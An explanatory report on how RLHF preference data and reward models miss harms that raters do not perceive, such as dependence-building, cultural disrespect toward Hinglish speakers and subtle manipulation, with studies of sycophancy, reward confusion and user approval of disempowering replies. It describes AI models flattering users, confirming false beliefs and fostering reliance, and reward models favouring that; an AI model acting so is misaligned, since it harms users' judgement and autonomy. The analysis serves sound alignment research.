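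On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. It said that, for such a category, staff define the harm and write a guide to good and bad replies, which it calls a taxonomy. They then measure how often the problem occurs, check their approach with outside experts, change the model and measure again. The system card for GPT-5.1, published the following month, reported scores for emotional reliance.

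Naming the category did not settle every case, since clinicians who judged the model's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Adding a category to the tests also doesn't change what raters do when they compare two replies. A developer can learn from the test that training has made a model more possessive of its users, but the labels that caused this are still in the data, and someone has to correct or outweigh them.

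OpenAI's example shows that a harm can have a name and still be left off the list of harm categories. DeepMind had written a rule against building relationships with users three years earlier. OpenAI's priorities changed in 2025, after a year of widespread public attention to the risks of emotional attachment to chatbots.

A developer could also look for missing categories in the choices raters have already made. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) derive principles from human choices instead of writing the principles first. They show a language model pairs of responses, along with which one people chose, and prompt it to propose principles that would explain the choices, such as "select the more polite output". They then group similar proposals and test how well each one predicts the choices. In theory, this could identify a shared unease that raters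 can't describe.

But by default, the method discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons, to avoid rules that are too specific to generalise. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a dataset drawn from ordinary use, a principle about dependence would almost certainly fall below the threshold. A developer could lower the threshold, but this would let in many spurious principles. The developer could also run the method only on conversations with lonely users, but would first have to suspect a problem in those conversations.

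## Who the raters are, and whether cultural disrespect reaches the data

A list of harms can prompt raters to look for cultural disrespect, but whether they recognise it often depends on where they grew up and which languages they speak. Suppose a user in Delhi asks an assistant to check a message to a colleague: "Meeting postpone ho gayi hai." This is Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for "The meeting has been postponed." One reply says the message is ready to send. The other says, "Here it is in correct Hindi: Baithak sthagit ho gayi hai." Khanna and Li point out that "correct" Hindi usually means formal written Hindi, which leaves out the Hinglish and regional varieties millions of people speak every day.

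The label depends on who rates the pair. A rater who speaks Hinglish may find the second reply condescending, while one who knows no Hindi sees only a helpful correction.

### What is known about the raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. Among the 19 who answered a demographic survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The group was not mainly Western, but 40 people can't represent many cultures. If a community makes up 2% of a population, a random sample of 40 raters has a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including nobody from it.

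Outsiders can rarely check who rated a dataset. HH-RLHF includes the chosen and rejected responses but no information about the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, criticised earlier datasets for using small or biased samples from narrow crowdwork and technology communities, and for providing little information about their participants. They linked every rating in PRISM to the rater's profile. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, but all spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

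*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 30 September 2026) notes that the preference data open to outside analysis does not reliably include even anonymous rater IDs. Developers could report more by using the format in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), which has a field for annotators' demographics. But they would have to collect the information first, and some raters have good reasons not to give it.

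### Group differences in judgements of harm

Four datasets help show how much the choice of raters matters: PRISM; DICES, from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023); D3CODE, from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024); and DIVE, from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, the larger study's US-only part | 104 people in the United States | 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by everyone |
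| D3CODE | 4,309 people in 21 countries | 4,554 social media comments in English |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Replies in 8,011 of their own conversations |
| DIVE | 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity | 1,000 prompts with the images that AI models made from them |

In DIVE, raters scored how harmful they personally found each image. Black raters gave a higher score than White raters 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Women scored higher than men 55% of the time, and the youngest raters scored higher than the oldest 50.3% of the time. These gaps are modest, and the groups' scores overlap heavily. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find the image, the figures fell to 53% for Black and White raters and 52% for women and men. Raters may be able to anticipate some reactions they don't share, so a developer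 could recover part of the difference by asking that second question.

The differences were clearest for images involving bias. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety checks by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Black and Latinx raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 that the remaining raters would pass, or about one in 18. The share would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters.

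Those earlier raters, who had training in safety policy, missed many of the bias images that DIVE's raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference.

Aroyo and colleagues found a similar gap between experts and the public in DICES. For 30% of conversations, Google's safety experts said "unsafe" and most of the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened for only 4%. The experts were applying policies they had helped write, including rules about politics and endorsing products, so some of the 30% probably broke policy without harming anyone.

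Broad demographic categories can hide differences among raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,340 conversations from DICES and found no clear effect of ethnicity alone for most groups. But South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who recruits "Asian women" as one group could therefore recruit raters whose opposing tendencies cancel out.

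In the same analysis, Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with no difference. A dataset can include members of a small community but too few to show how they judge content.

### Why higher harm scores may not change a comparison

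All four datasets asked people to score or classify items, and a difference in scores need not carry over to pairwise comparison. Suppose one group rates everything ten points more harmful than another group. Both groups still rank any two responses in the same order, so they choose the same one. A group changes the labels only if the gap in harm it sees between two responses differs from the gap everyone else sees.

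In D3CODE, most raters in North America and the Arab countries found a comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes offensive, but not a comment that mockingly called someone a "child predator Christian". Most raters in the Indian region and sub-Saharan Africa found the second comment offensive but not the first. If raters had compared the two comments as a pair, their preferences would probably have differed by region.

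Davani and colleagues chose these comments as examples of unusually strong disagreement, and a region might have had only three raters per comment, so one person could have changed the result. The wider pattern is more reliable. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation, where cultural disrespect is likely.

Where raters live still predicts little about how any one of them will rate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, raters in the same region scored 0.09 to 0.14, and raters in different regions scored 0.09 to 0.11. The researchers also grouped people by their answers to a moral values questionnaire. One of the six groups agreed more among themselves than any region did, but another agreed less. Recruiting by country therefore gives a developer some variety, but not a dependable sample of outlooks.

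PRISM is large but gives less direct evidence. Each participant wrote their own prompts and rated the replies, so people from different cultures seldom judged the same pair. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues showed that background was related to which topics people raised, and a participant who never asked about their religion had no chance to rate how a model talks about it.

### When one rater in ten sees the harm

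Even when some raters perceive a harm, their choices have to compete with everyone else's. In the lonely-user example, raters who perceive the dependence-building pick response A 27% of the time, and raters who miss it pick A 73% of the time. If 10% of the pool perceives it, the chance that a randomly drawn rater picks A is:

0.10 × 0.27 + 0.90 × 0.73 = 0.68

Developers sometimes collect several labels for a pair and keep the majority's choice. If five raters are drawn from this pool and each vote independently goes to A with a probability of 0.68, the majority will pick A about 81% of the time.

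| Share of raters who perceive the harm | A random rater picks A | A majority of five picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 68% | 82% |
| 30% | 59% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding raters makes the result of a majority vote more one-sided. With 25 raters from the same pool, A wins about 97% of the time. This helps when the minority votes are mistakes, but here it removes most of the evidence that anyone objected.

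The effect carries over to the reward model. A model trained on individual raters' labels would score A about 0.8 points above B, compared with 1 point if nobody perceived the harm. A model trained on the majority verdicts of five raters would score A about 1.5 points above B. A developer who wants the minority to have some influence should therefore keep every label instead of reducing them to one verdict per pair.

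### One score for raters who disagree

Even if developers keep every label, the reward model still gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when raters differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's income or first language. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such choices ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. The proof assumes that developers have unlimited labels and compare every pair of responses equally often.

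A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses, as the three replies to the lonely user illustrate. Response C curtly invites the user to confide in the assistant, and one rater in ten perceives the dependence-building.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 68% | 73% | 71% |
| Response B | 32% | – | 54% | 43% |
| Response C | 27% | 46% | – | 37% |

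The reward model ranks A first, although the minority of raters who perceive the harm would put B first. The other raters consider B and C equally good, so the minority's votes alone put B ahead of C. A harm that few raters perceive can therefore still affect the ranking when the majority has no preference between two responses.

A minority that cares deeply has much less influence when the majority slightly prefers the opposite. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college and learns from customer feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The assistant then learns to mention the grants less, which slightly pleases the majority and leaves poorer students without information they need.

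Suppose that nine users in ten prefer the reply with the "corrected" Hindi by one point, and that one in ten find it demeaning and prefer the other reply by two points. The corrected reply wins 67% of comparisons. If the minority preferred the other reply by 20 points instead of two, the corrected reply would still win 66%, but its average value to users, relative to the other reply, would fall from +0.7 to −1.1 points. The win rate barely changes because a rater, however offended, can only choose the other reply every time.

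More data would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of responses from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Asking raters how strongly they feel would help, but the researchers warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A person who gets furious whenever a reply mentions another religion would also gain influence.

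The reply with the highest Borda count is not always the majority's first choice. Suppose nine raters in ten rank a disrespectful reply first and a respectful one second, with nine mediocre replies below them. The tenth rater puts the respectful reply first and the disrespectful one last. If everyone always votes for the reply they rank higher, the disrespectful reply wins 90% of its comparisons. The respectful reply wins only 10% of its comparisons with the disrespectful one but all of those with the nine mediocre ones, for an average of 91%. The reward model therefore ranks the respectful reply first, though only one rater in ten does.

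Developers seldom compare that many replies to a single prompt, and PRISM's participants saw at most four. The example also shows that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences. The tenth rater gets the result they want by choosing mediocre replies over the disrespectful one, even if they think those are worse.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version of their method, the reward model outputs an average score μ and a spread σ for each response, and predicts choices as follows:

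P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. A response that some raters like and others find insulting should get a large spread.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They gave the reward model both sets of labels mixed together, without marking which was which. The method detected the conflict. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the mixture.

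They then ranked responses by the bottom of the range instead of the average, so a response had to satisfy nearly everyone to rank highly. They tested the rankings on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model. Ranking by the bottom of the range reduced how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher from 30.5% to 20.3%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.4% to 66.4%. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. In a second version of the method, the change lowered the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy.

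Cultural disrespect would be harder to detect this way. In that test, half of the labels followed each instruction, but only one rater in a hundred may notice a particular slight. A large spread could also come from cultural differences, inconsistent rating or careless work. To find out which, the developer would still have to read the responses, preferably with someone who could explain the objection.

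Other methods, such as the jury learning that Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, keep dissenting raters' views separate instead of merging them into one verdict. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to small models representing particular communities, so developers can add a community without retraining the general model. For the user in Delhi, a model built with Hinglish speakers could flag the correction before the assistant sends it. These approaches require data on which raters belong to which community, and most preference data doesn't include that.

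### When a more diverse pool helps

Recruiting raters from different backgrounds can add people who notice things the existing raters don't. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that marginalised groups are sometimes especially good at finding hidden problems because they know both their own perspective and the dominant one. They give the example of primate research, where social hierarchies had been explained mainly through the behaviour of males, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

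The primatologists could publish and argue for their objections, but a rater can only choose between two responses. Recruiting a rater who perceives a harm helps only if that person receives the relevant pairs and the developer gives their choices enough weight. If one rater in ten perceives the harm and the developer assigns five raters to a pair at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them perceives it.

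Sending pairs to raters who are likely to recognise the disrespect in them would improve those odds. A developer can easily send conversations in Hinglish to people who speak it. Slights based on caste, the system of inherited social rank in South Asia, are harder to route because they may not be obvious from the language. An all-Indian pool might miss them if its members came from similar castes. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, and acknowledged that the social categories that matter vary by region.

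Raters from different backgrounds may also share an influence unrelated to culture. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, so combining their labels would not remove the shift. They have not yet tested this, but raters in Nairobi and Manila who work for the same contractor could face the same quotas.

Rater diversity helps least when the affected group has a hermeneutical gap. A Hinglish speaker who learnt at school that formal Hindi is the proper kind may thank the assistant for the correction. Khanna and Li cite studies of similar attitudes in China, where some professionals play up stereotypes about their own culture to get ahead, and tourism writing repeats the idea that Chinese people's English is deficient. Recruiting more people who share the attitude would add votes for the disrespectful reply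 while making the dataset look more representative.

A Hinglish speaker who notices a slight but can't name it may still vote against the response that contains it. Being unable to name the slight therefore keeps it out of the data only when it leads people to overlook the slight or accept it as help.

### What discussion adds, and what it costs

Raters usually work alone, so they can't easily find out whether others share a reaction. A Hinglish speaker who feels stupid after reading the correction may blame their own Hindi. If five others in a room describe the same feeling, the speaker has reason to suspect the reply instead. Carmita Wood's group arrived at a name for sexual harassment in a similar way.

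Some researchers have brought this kind of discussion into AI development. For STELA (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues held focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) explains that participants discussed what norms AI systems should follow, rather than rating responses one by one. It also cites workshops in which South Asian communities defined their own measures of cultural representation, and reports that these offered richer insights than conventional numerical scores.

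*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* applies the idea to healthcare chatbots. In its project, Samiksha, community members help collect the data and work with specialists to create the evaluation categories. This gives participants a say in what the evaluation covers, which a pairwise comparison never does. If they objected to assistants that "correct" Hinglish, the developer could add a category for this behavior, write pairs in which only one reply corrects the Hinglish, and ask Hinglish speakers to compare them.

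In a group discussion, confident speakers can dominate, and a facilitator who suggests a word for a vague complaint may shape what people then remember. Participants may also agree on a norm that others in their community reject. Comparing the conclusions of several groups that never met would show which concerns arise independently. Asking people to judge some responses alone before the discussion would record reactions that the group might talk them out of.

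The work also burdens the people it is meant to protect. Each rater in DICES-350 judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. At a median of two minutes each, that is almost 12 hours of reading. In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to view or skip it, and paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. These precautions reduce the distress, but raters still have to look at a stereotype to report it.

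The smaller the community, the more work falls on each member. If Hinglish speakers checked each of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs once, at a minute per pair, the job would take 2,680 hours, or almost seven full working weeks for each of ten people. A few afternoons of discussion could instead produce a rule that applies to all the pairs. But the participants would have to describe humiliating experiences to strangers, and a developer that asks this of them owes them fair pay and an account of what it changed as a result.

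## What the reward model learns when a harm is missing from the labels

However a developer recruits its raters, their judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores. How the reward model scores a harm depends on how strongly that harm moved the raters' choices, and in which direction. Suppose raters choose as if each response were worth:

u(x) = a × quality(x) + b × harm(x)

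Quality stands for whatever raters can see and like in a response, and a and b are the weights they give to quality and harm. Raters don't calculate with these weights, which only summarise how they choose. Suppose also that the reward model can detect both features, and that enough pairs differ in each independently. The fitting penalty is then smallest when the reward model's weights equal a and b, so a perfectly fitted model reproduces what raters overlook as well as what they get right.

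### Four ways to weigh the same harm

For the lonely user, quality is warmth and the harm is dependence-building. Response A scores 2 for warmth and 1 for dependence-building, B scores 1 and 0, and C scores 1 and 1. With a set to 1, the reward model's scores depend on b as follows:

| How raters treat dependence-building | b | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it double | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | B, A, C |
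| Dislike it faintly, with no name for it | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 | A, B, C |
| Don't perceive it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A, then B and C level |
| Feel it as a benefit | +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B |

When raters miss a harm that only one of two responses has, their labels are misleading evidence that the harm doesn't matter. If both responses shared the harm, the labels would fit any weight on it. But B and C are equally warm and only C builds dependence, so raters who miss the dependence split evenly between them. A reward model that started with a weight of −2 on dependence would predict that 88% choose B. Its average penalty on those labels would be 1.13, against 0.69 for a model that predicts an even split, so training would push the weight towards zero. More labels of this kind would make that outcome more certain.

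A b of −0.2 means that raters pick the harmless response 55% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. The reward model then correctly ranks B above C, but the penalty mostly affects close comparisons, because a fifth of a point of extra warmth offsets one unit of dependence-building. If dependence-building should count twice as much as warmth, offsetting one unit should take two points.

If raters enjoy replies that build dependence, the reward model ranks C above B even though C is no warmer. Making a reply build dependence then raises its score even when nothing else about the reply improves.

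These weights also assume that the reward model measures quality well. Suppose replies that build dependence tend to mention details the user gave earlier, that raters value this at 0.3 points on average, and that the reward model is bad at detecting it. The reward model can then predict choices better by adding the missing 0.3 points to its weight on dependence-building, which becomes roughly b + 0.3 for small differences. If raters slightly dislike the harm (b = −0.2), the reward model would slightly reward it (+0.1).

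### When raters catch a fault in some pairs and miss it in others

A rater may notice a fault in one pair and overlook it in the next, so b need not stay the same. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a second formula:

implied score gap = η + β × Δ

The implied score gap is the difference in scores that would explain the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after weighing everything relevant. β scales that difference by how much of it a rater with limited attention notices, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. When raters split evenly, the formula treats the responses as tied, whether they are about equally good or one is much worse in a way raters can't see.

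Xing also gives an example in which most raters choose correctly in every pair, yet the reward model gets the order wrong. The reply about the expensive course can illustrate it. Reply X gives honest advice and is worth 2 points. Reply Y contains the invented buyers and is worth 1. Reply Z copies Y but gives the wrong refund deadline, and is worth 0. Y and Z differ only in that date, so raters who compare them look it up and choose Y 88% of the time. X is worded differently from both, so its advantages are harder to spot, and raters choose it over each of them only 60% of the time.

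If the developer collects equally many labels on all three pairs, the reward model gives X about 0.98 points, Y about 1.11 and Z 0. The manipulative reply, Y, scores highest, although most raters who compared it with the honest reply, X, preferred X. The raters' choices imply that X is 0.4 points ahead of Y, that Y is 2 points ahead of Z, and that X is only 0.4 points ahead of Z. No single set of scores fits all three gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 60% for X and 64% for Y because Y beats Z so often.

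Xing looked for signs of this in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). If one score per AI model explained the votes, the gap from model A to model C would equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, apart from chance. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 4.2% of the variation in the gaps fitted no set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). That rules out a single score per model for these votes, but uneven attention is only one possible cause. Combining votes from many people on many prompts can also produce gaps that don't add up. The misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

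Response times might help to separate the two kinds of tie. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore carried information about the size of the gap that the choices did not. Xing recommends recording response times and distrusting near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety. This would help with raters who hesitate, but a rater who misses the dependence-building in response A has no reason to hesitate, because A is plainly warmer. Such raters choose quickly and produce a 73% majority.

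### A cue that usually comes with the harm

Raters can also react to something that accompanies the harm. Suppose they find the phrase "I'm always here" cloying and take a point off for it, without noticing dependence-building. Suppose also that, in the training pairs, the phrase appears in every reply that builds dependence and in no others. The reward model has to learn one weight for the phrase and another for dependence-building, but the labels determine only their sum, which is −1.

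| What the reward model penalises | Phrase and dependence together | Dependence without the phrase | Phrase without dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the phrase | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only dependence-building | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half of each | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three reward models predict the training labels equally well, and would do equally well on test pairs from the same source. Their scores differ on kinds of replies that the training data did not include. For example, "Run your sister's message past me before you answer her" builds dependence without the phrase "I'm always here", while "I'm always here, so go and see your friends first" contains the phrase but discourages dependence.

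*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion and relates it to a well-known problem in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an AI player trained to get the coin may learn to run to the right instead, and nobody can tell until someone moves the coin.

Moving the coin during training would solve the problem in CoinRun, because the game awards points for the coin wherever it is. Adding varied pairs won't have the same effect if raters react only to the phrase. Given pairs in which the phrase appears without dependence-building, or the reverse, these raters will reject the phrase and split evenly on the dependence-building. The reward model will then learn to penalise the phrase rather than the harm. Varied pairs help only if some raters perceive the harm when the phrase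 is absent.

Methods that try to remove irrelevant influences from reward models face the same difficulty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that separates the features that determine a response's reward from incidental ones, such as length or style, and ignores the incidental ones. But if raters chose a response because of the phrase, then according to the labels the phrase is the cause and dependence-building is incidental, so a method that worked perfectly on those labels would discard the harm.

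### Rewards that fit the data equally well

The general name for this problem is partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for different kinds of data, including comparisons.

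"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" treats a data source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂, and a learning method may end up with either. Let g be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). For example, adding ten points to every reply to a prompt is harmless because the best reply stays the same. But if the data can't distinguish a reward for the phrase from a reward for dependence-building, the best reply under one reward function may be harmful under the other.

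In their analysis, comparisons work well under ideal conditions. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the developer has unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, the data determine the reward of everything that can happen. Noise in the choices helps because how often people pick the worse option reveals how much worse it is, whereas choices without mistakes would reveal only the order of the options. The comparisons developers collect for chat assistants are more limited, because the two responses nearly always answer the same prompt and come from a narrow range of models.

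The guarantee fails when the reward function is used in a setting unlike the one where it was learned. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two settings have very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others. They studied simplified environments with a finite number of states rather than language models. By analogy, if a reply builds dependence in a way the training pairs never contained, its score depends on the reward model's starting point and design rather than on the labels.

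Their analysis also assumes that people's choices follow the true reward. When raters don't perceive a harm, unlimited data can identify the reward implied by their choices exactly, with b = 0, but that reward will still be wrong. Xing shows that a developer can't detect this error from the labels, because for any values the developer might assign to the responses, some combination of the raters' attention and habits would produce exactly the same choices.

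### Whether pretraining resolves the ambiguity

In the hopeful case, the reward model penalises subtle manipulation that raters miss, because of what it learned as a language model before it was trained on labels. The text it learned from then probably included novels about controlling partners, advice columns and accounts of leaving cults, so it may already represent manipulation as a single concept with many forms. If raters reject a few clumsy examples, training might attach the penalty to that whole concept, including the subtle forms.

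Some findings fit this reading. Kirk and colleagues made Llama-3.1-70B more or less relationship-seeking by adjusting its internal activity, which suggests the model had some internal representation of that behaviour. Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the disempowerment in conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Claude also had a written description of each level, which a reward model doesn't get.

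To learn to penalise a harm, a reward model that can represent it also needs labels that favour responses without it. If raters see varied examples of manipulation and are indifferent to all of them, training pushes the weight the model gives to manipulation towards zero. If raters enjoy flattery, the model could generalise from their labels and reward kinds of flattery that no rater saw.

Experiments with simulated robots show that a reward model can appear accurate and still be badly wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks and labeled them according to a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

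| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed a spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction, so it gave higher scores when the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In every task, the learned reward model scored the failing robot's behaviour above the successful robot's. Tien and colleagues suggest covering more situations in the data and asking for new labels as training proceeds. Their setup favoured these remedies because the labels came from the true reward. The reward models also had no information about feeding people beyond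 the comparisons, so the results don't count directly against the hopeful reading.

A more relevant study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models used as reward models rely too heavily on length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, comparing an exaggerated response with a plainer version. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, all trained on the same preference data.

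On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People mildly disfavoured features that the reward models favoured, which is more striking than the difference in strength that the paper emphasises in its summary, where the features predicted the models' preferences about three times as strongly as people's. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

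The training data contained only faint versions of some of these preferences. When only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry formula would convert to a lead of less than 0.2 points. The reward models probably learned to favour jargon because it often accompanied real expertise in the training data. They had been trained on vast amounts of text and could surely recognise jargon, but they still used it as a cue for quality.

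Sycophancy was a partial exception. The reward models preferred sycophantic responses about as often as people did, though they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. AI judges chose the sycophantic response 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. However, the sycophantic rewrites were blatant, and one began by congratulating the user on asking about exercise. People may judge such exaggerated flattery more harshly than the milder flattery in ordinary replies. The tests also used only single exchanges in English.

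Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated version of one feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favored sycophancy slightly less than people did and the extra pairs overcorrected them. Like deliberately varied pairs, this method requires someone to have a concept of the harm already.

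Developers who suspect a harm can check whether their reward model penalises the harm itself or only a cue associated with it. They can write pairs of replies in which the harm and the cue don't occur together, such as the replies about the sister's message and about seeing friends, and compare the scores. This takes a few hundred pairs and no new ratings.

### What Claude's users approved of

The best evidence on how people rate a harm they may not notice comes from real conversations. Sharma and colleagues used 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 to estimate how common disempowerment is. They also analysed 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 79.8% of those ratings were positive.

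The researchers separately assessed each conversation's potential for three kinds of disempowerment. The first was false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed that a user's neighbours were spying on them. The second was leaving moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person. The third was leaving decisions or personal messages to it. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation.

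Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief and, for example, acted on it, but well below average when they had acted against their own values or judgement. The low ratings are less informative because the researchers identified those conversations partly by users' dissatisfaction; they explain that the signs often included expressions of regret. The high ratings for false beliefs are more revealing, since people who have been misled have no reason to complain.

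In the formula's terms, these users behaved as if b were zero or positive until something made the harm visible. The ratings don't prove this, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Users who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't. Someone who asks for validation and gets it may also be rating other qualities, such as the conversation's warmth. Topic is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found consistent patterns across topics.

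The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during the period, especially after May 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started to leave ratings. In several personal topics, months with more conversations also had higher rates of disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. The researchers say this is consistent with a preference for such conversations, but it is weak evidence because two quantities that both rise over the same year will be correlated whether or not one affects the other.

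The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. It covers only Claude, whose users and behaviour may differ from those of other assistants. It considers conversations one at a time, so it misses regret that users felt later and never mentioned to Claude. AI models did the classification and sometimes got it wrong.

### A preference model tested on 360 prompts

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model passes on what users seem to like. They used a preference model, about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They drew N responses and kept the one the preference model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. As N grows, the selected responses show more clearly which kinds of response the preference model scores highly.

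To find prompts likely to elicit disempowering replies, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited one. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each conversation ten times under instructions to validate users and decide for them. The researchers kept 360 of the prompts that most often produced disempowering answers. They then drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, and had Opus 4.5 judge which responses supported disempowerment. For comparison, they included two hypothetical preference models, one that always picked a disempowering response when it could and one that always avoided them.

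Selecting responses with the real preference model did not substantially lower the share of disempowering ones. It did not substantially raise the share either, although the thumbs-up ratings might suggest that it would.

The researchers published some pairs in which the preference model favoured the response that their grader classed as disempowering. In one, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and writes, "just decide for me i cant think straight rn". One reply orders them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes, and scores 0.838. The other gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user, and scores −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference model predicts that people would choose the first reply 73% of the time.

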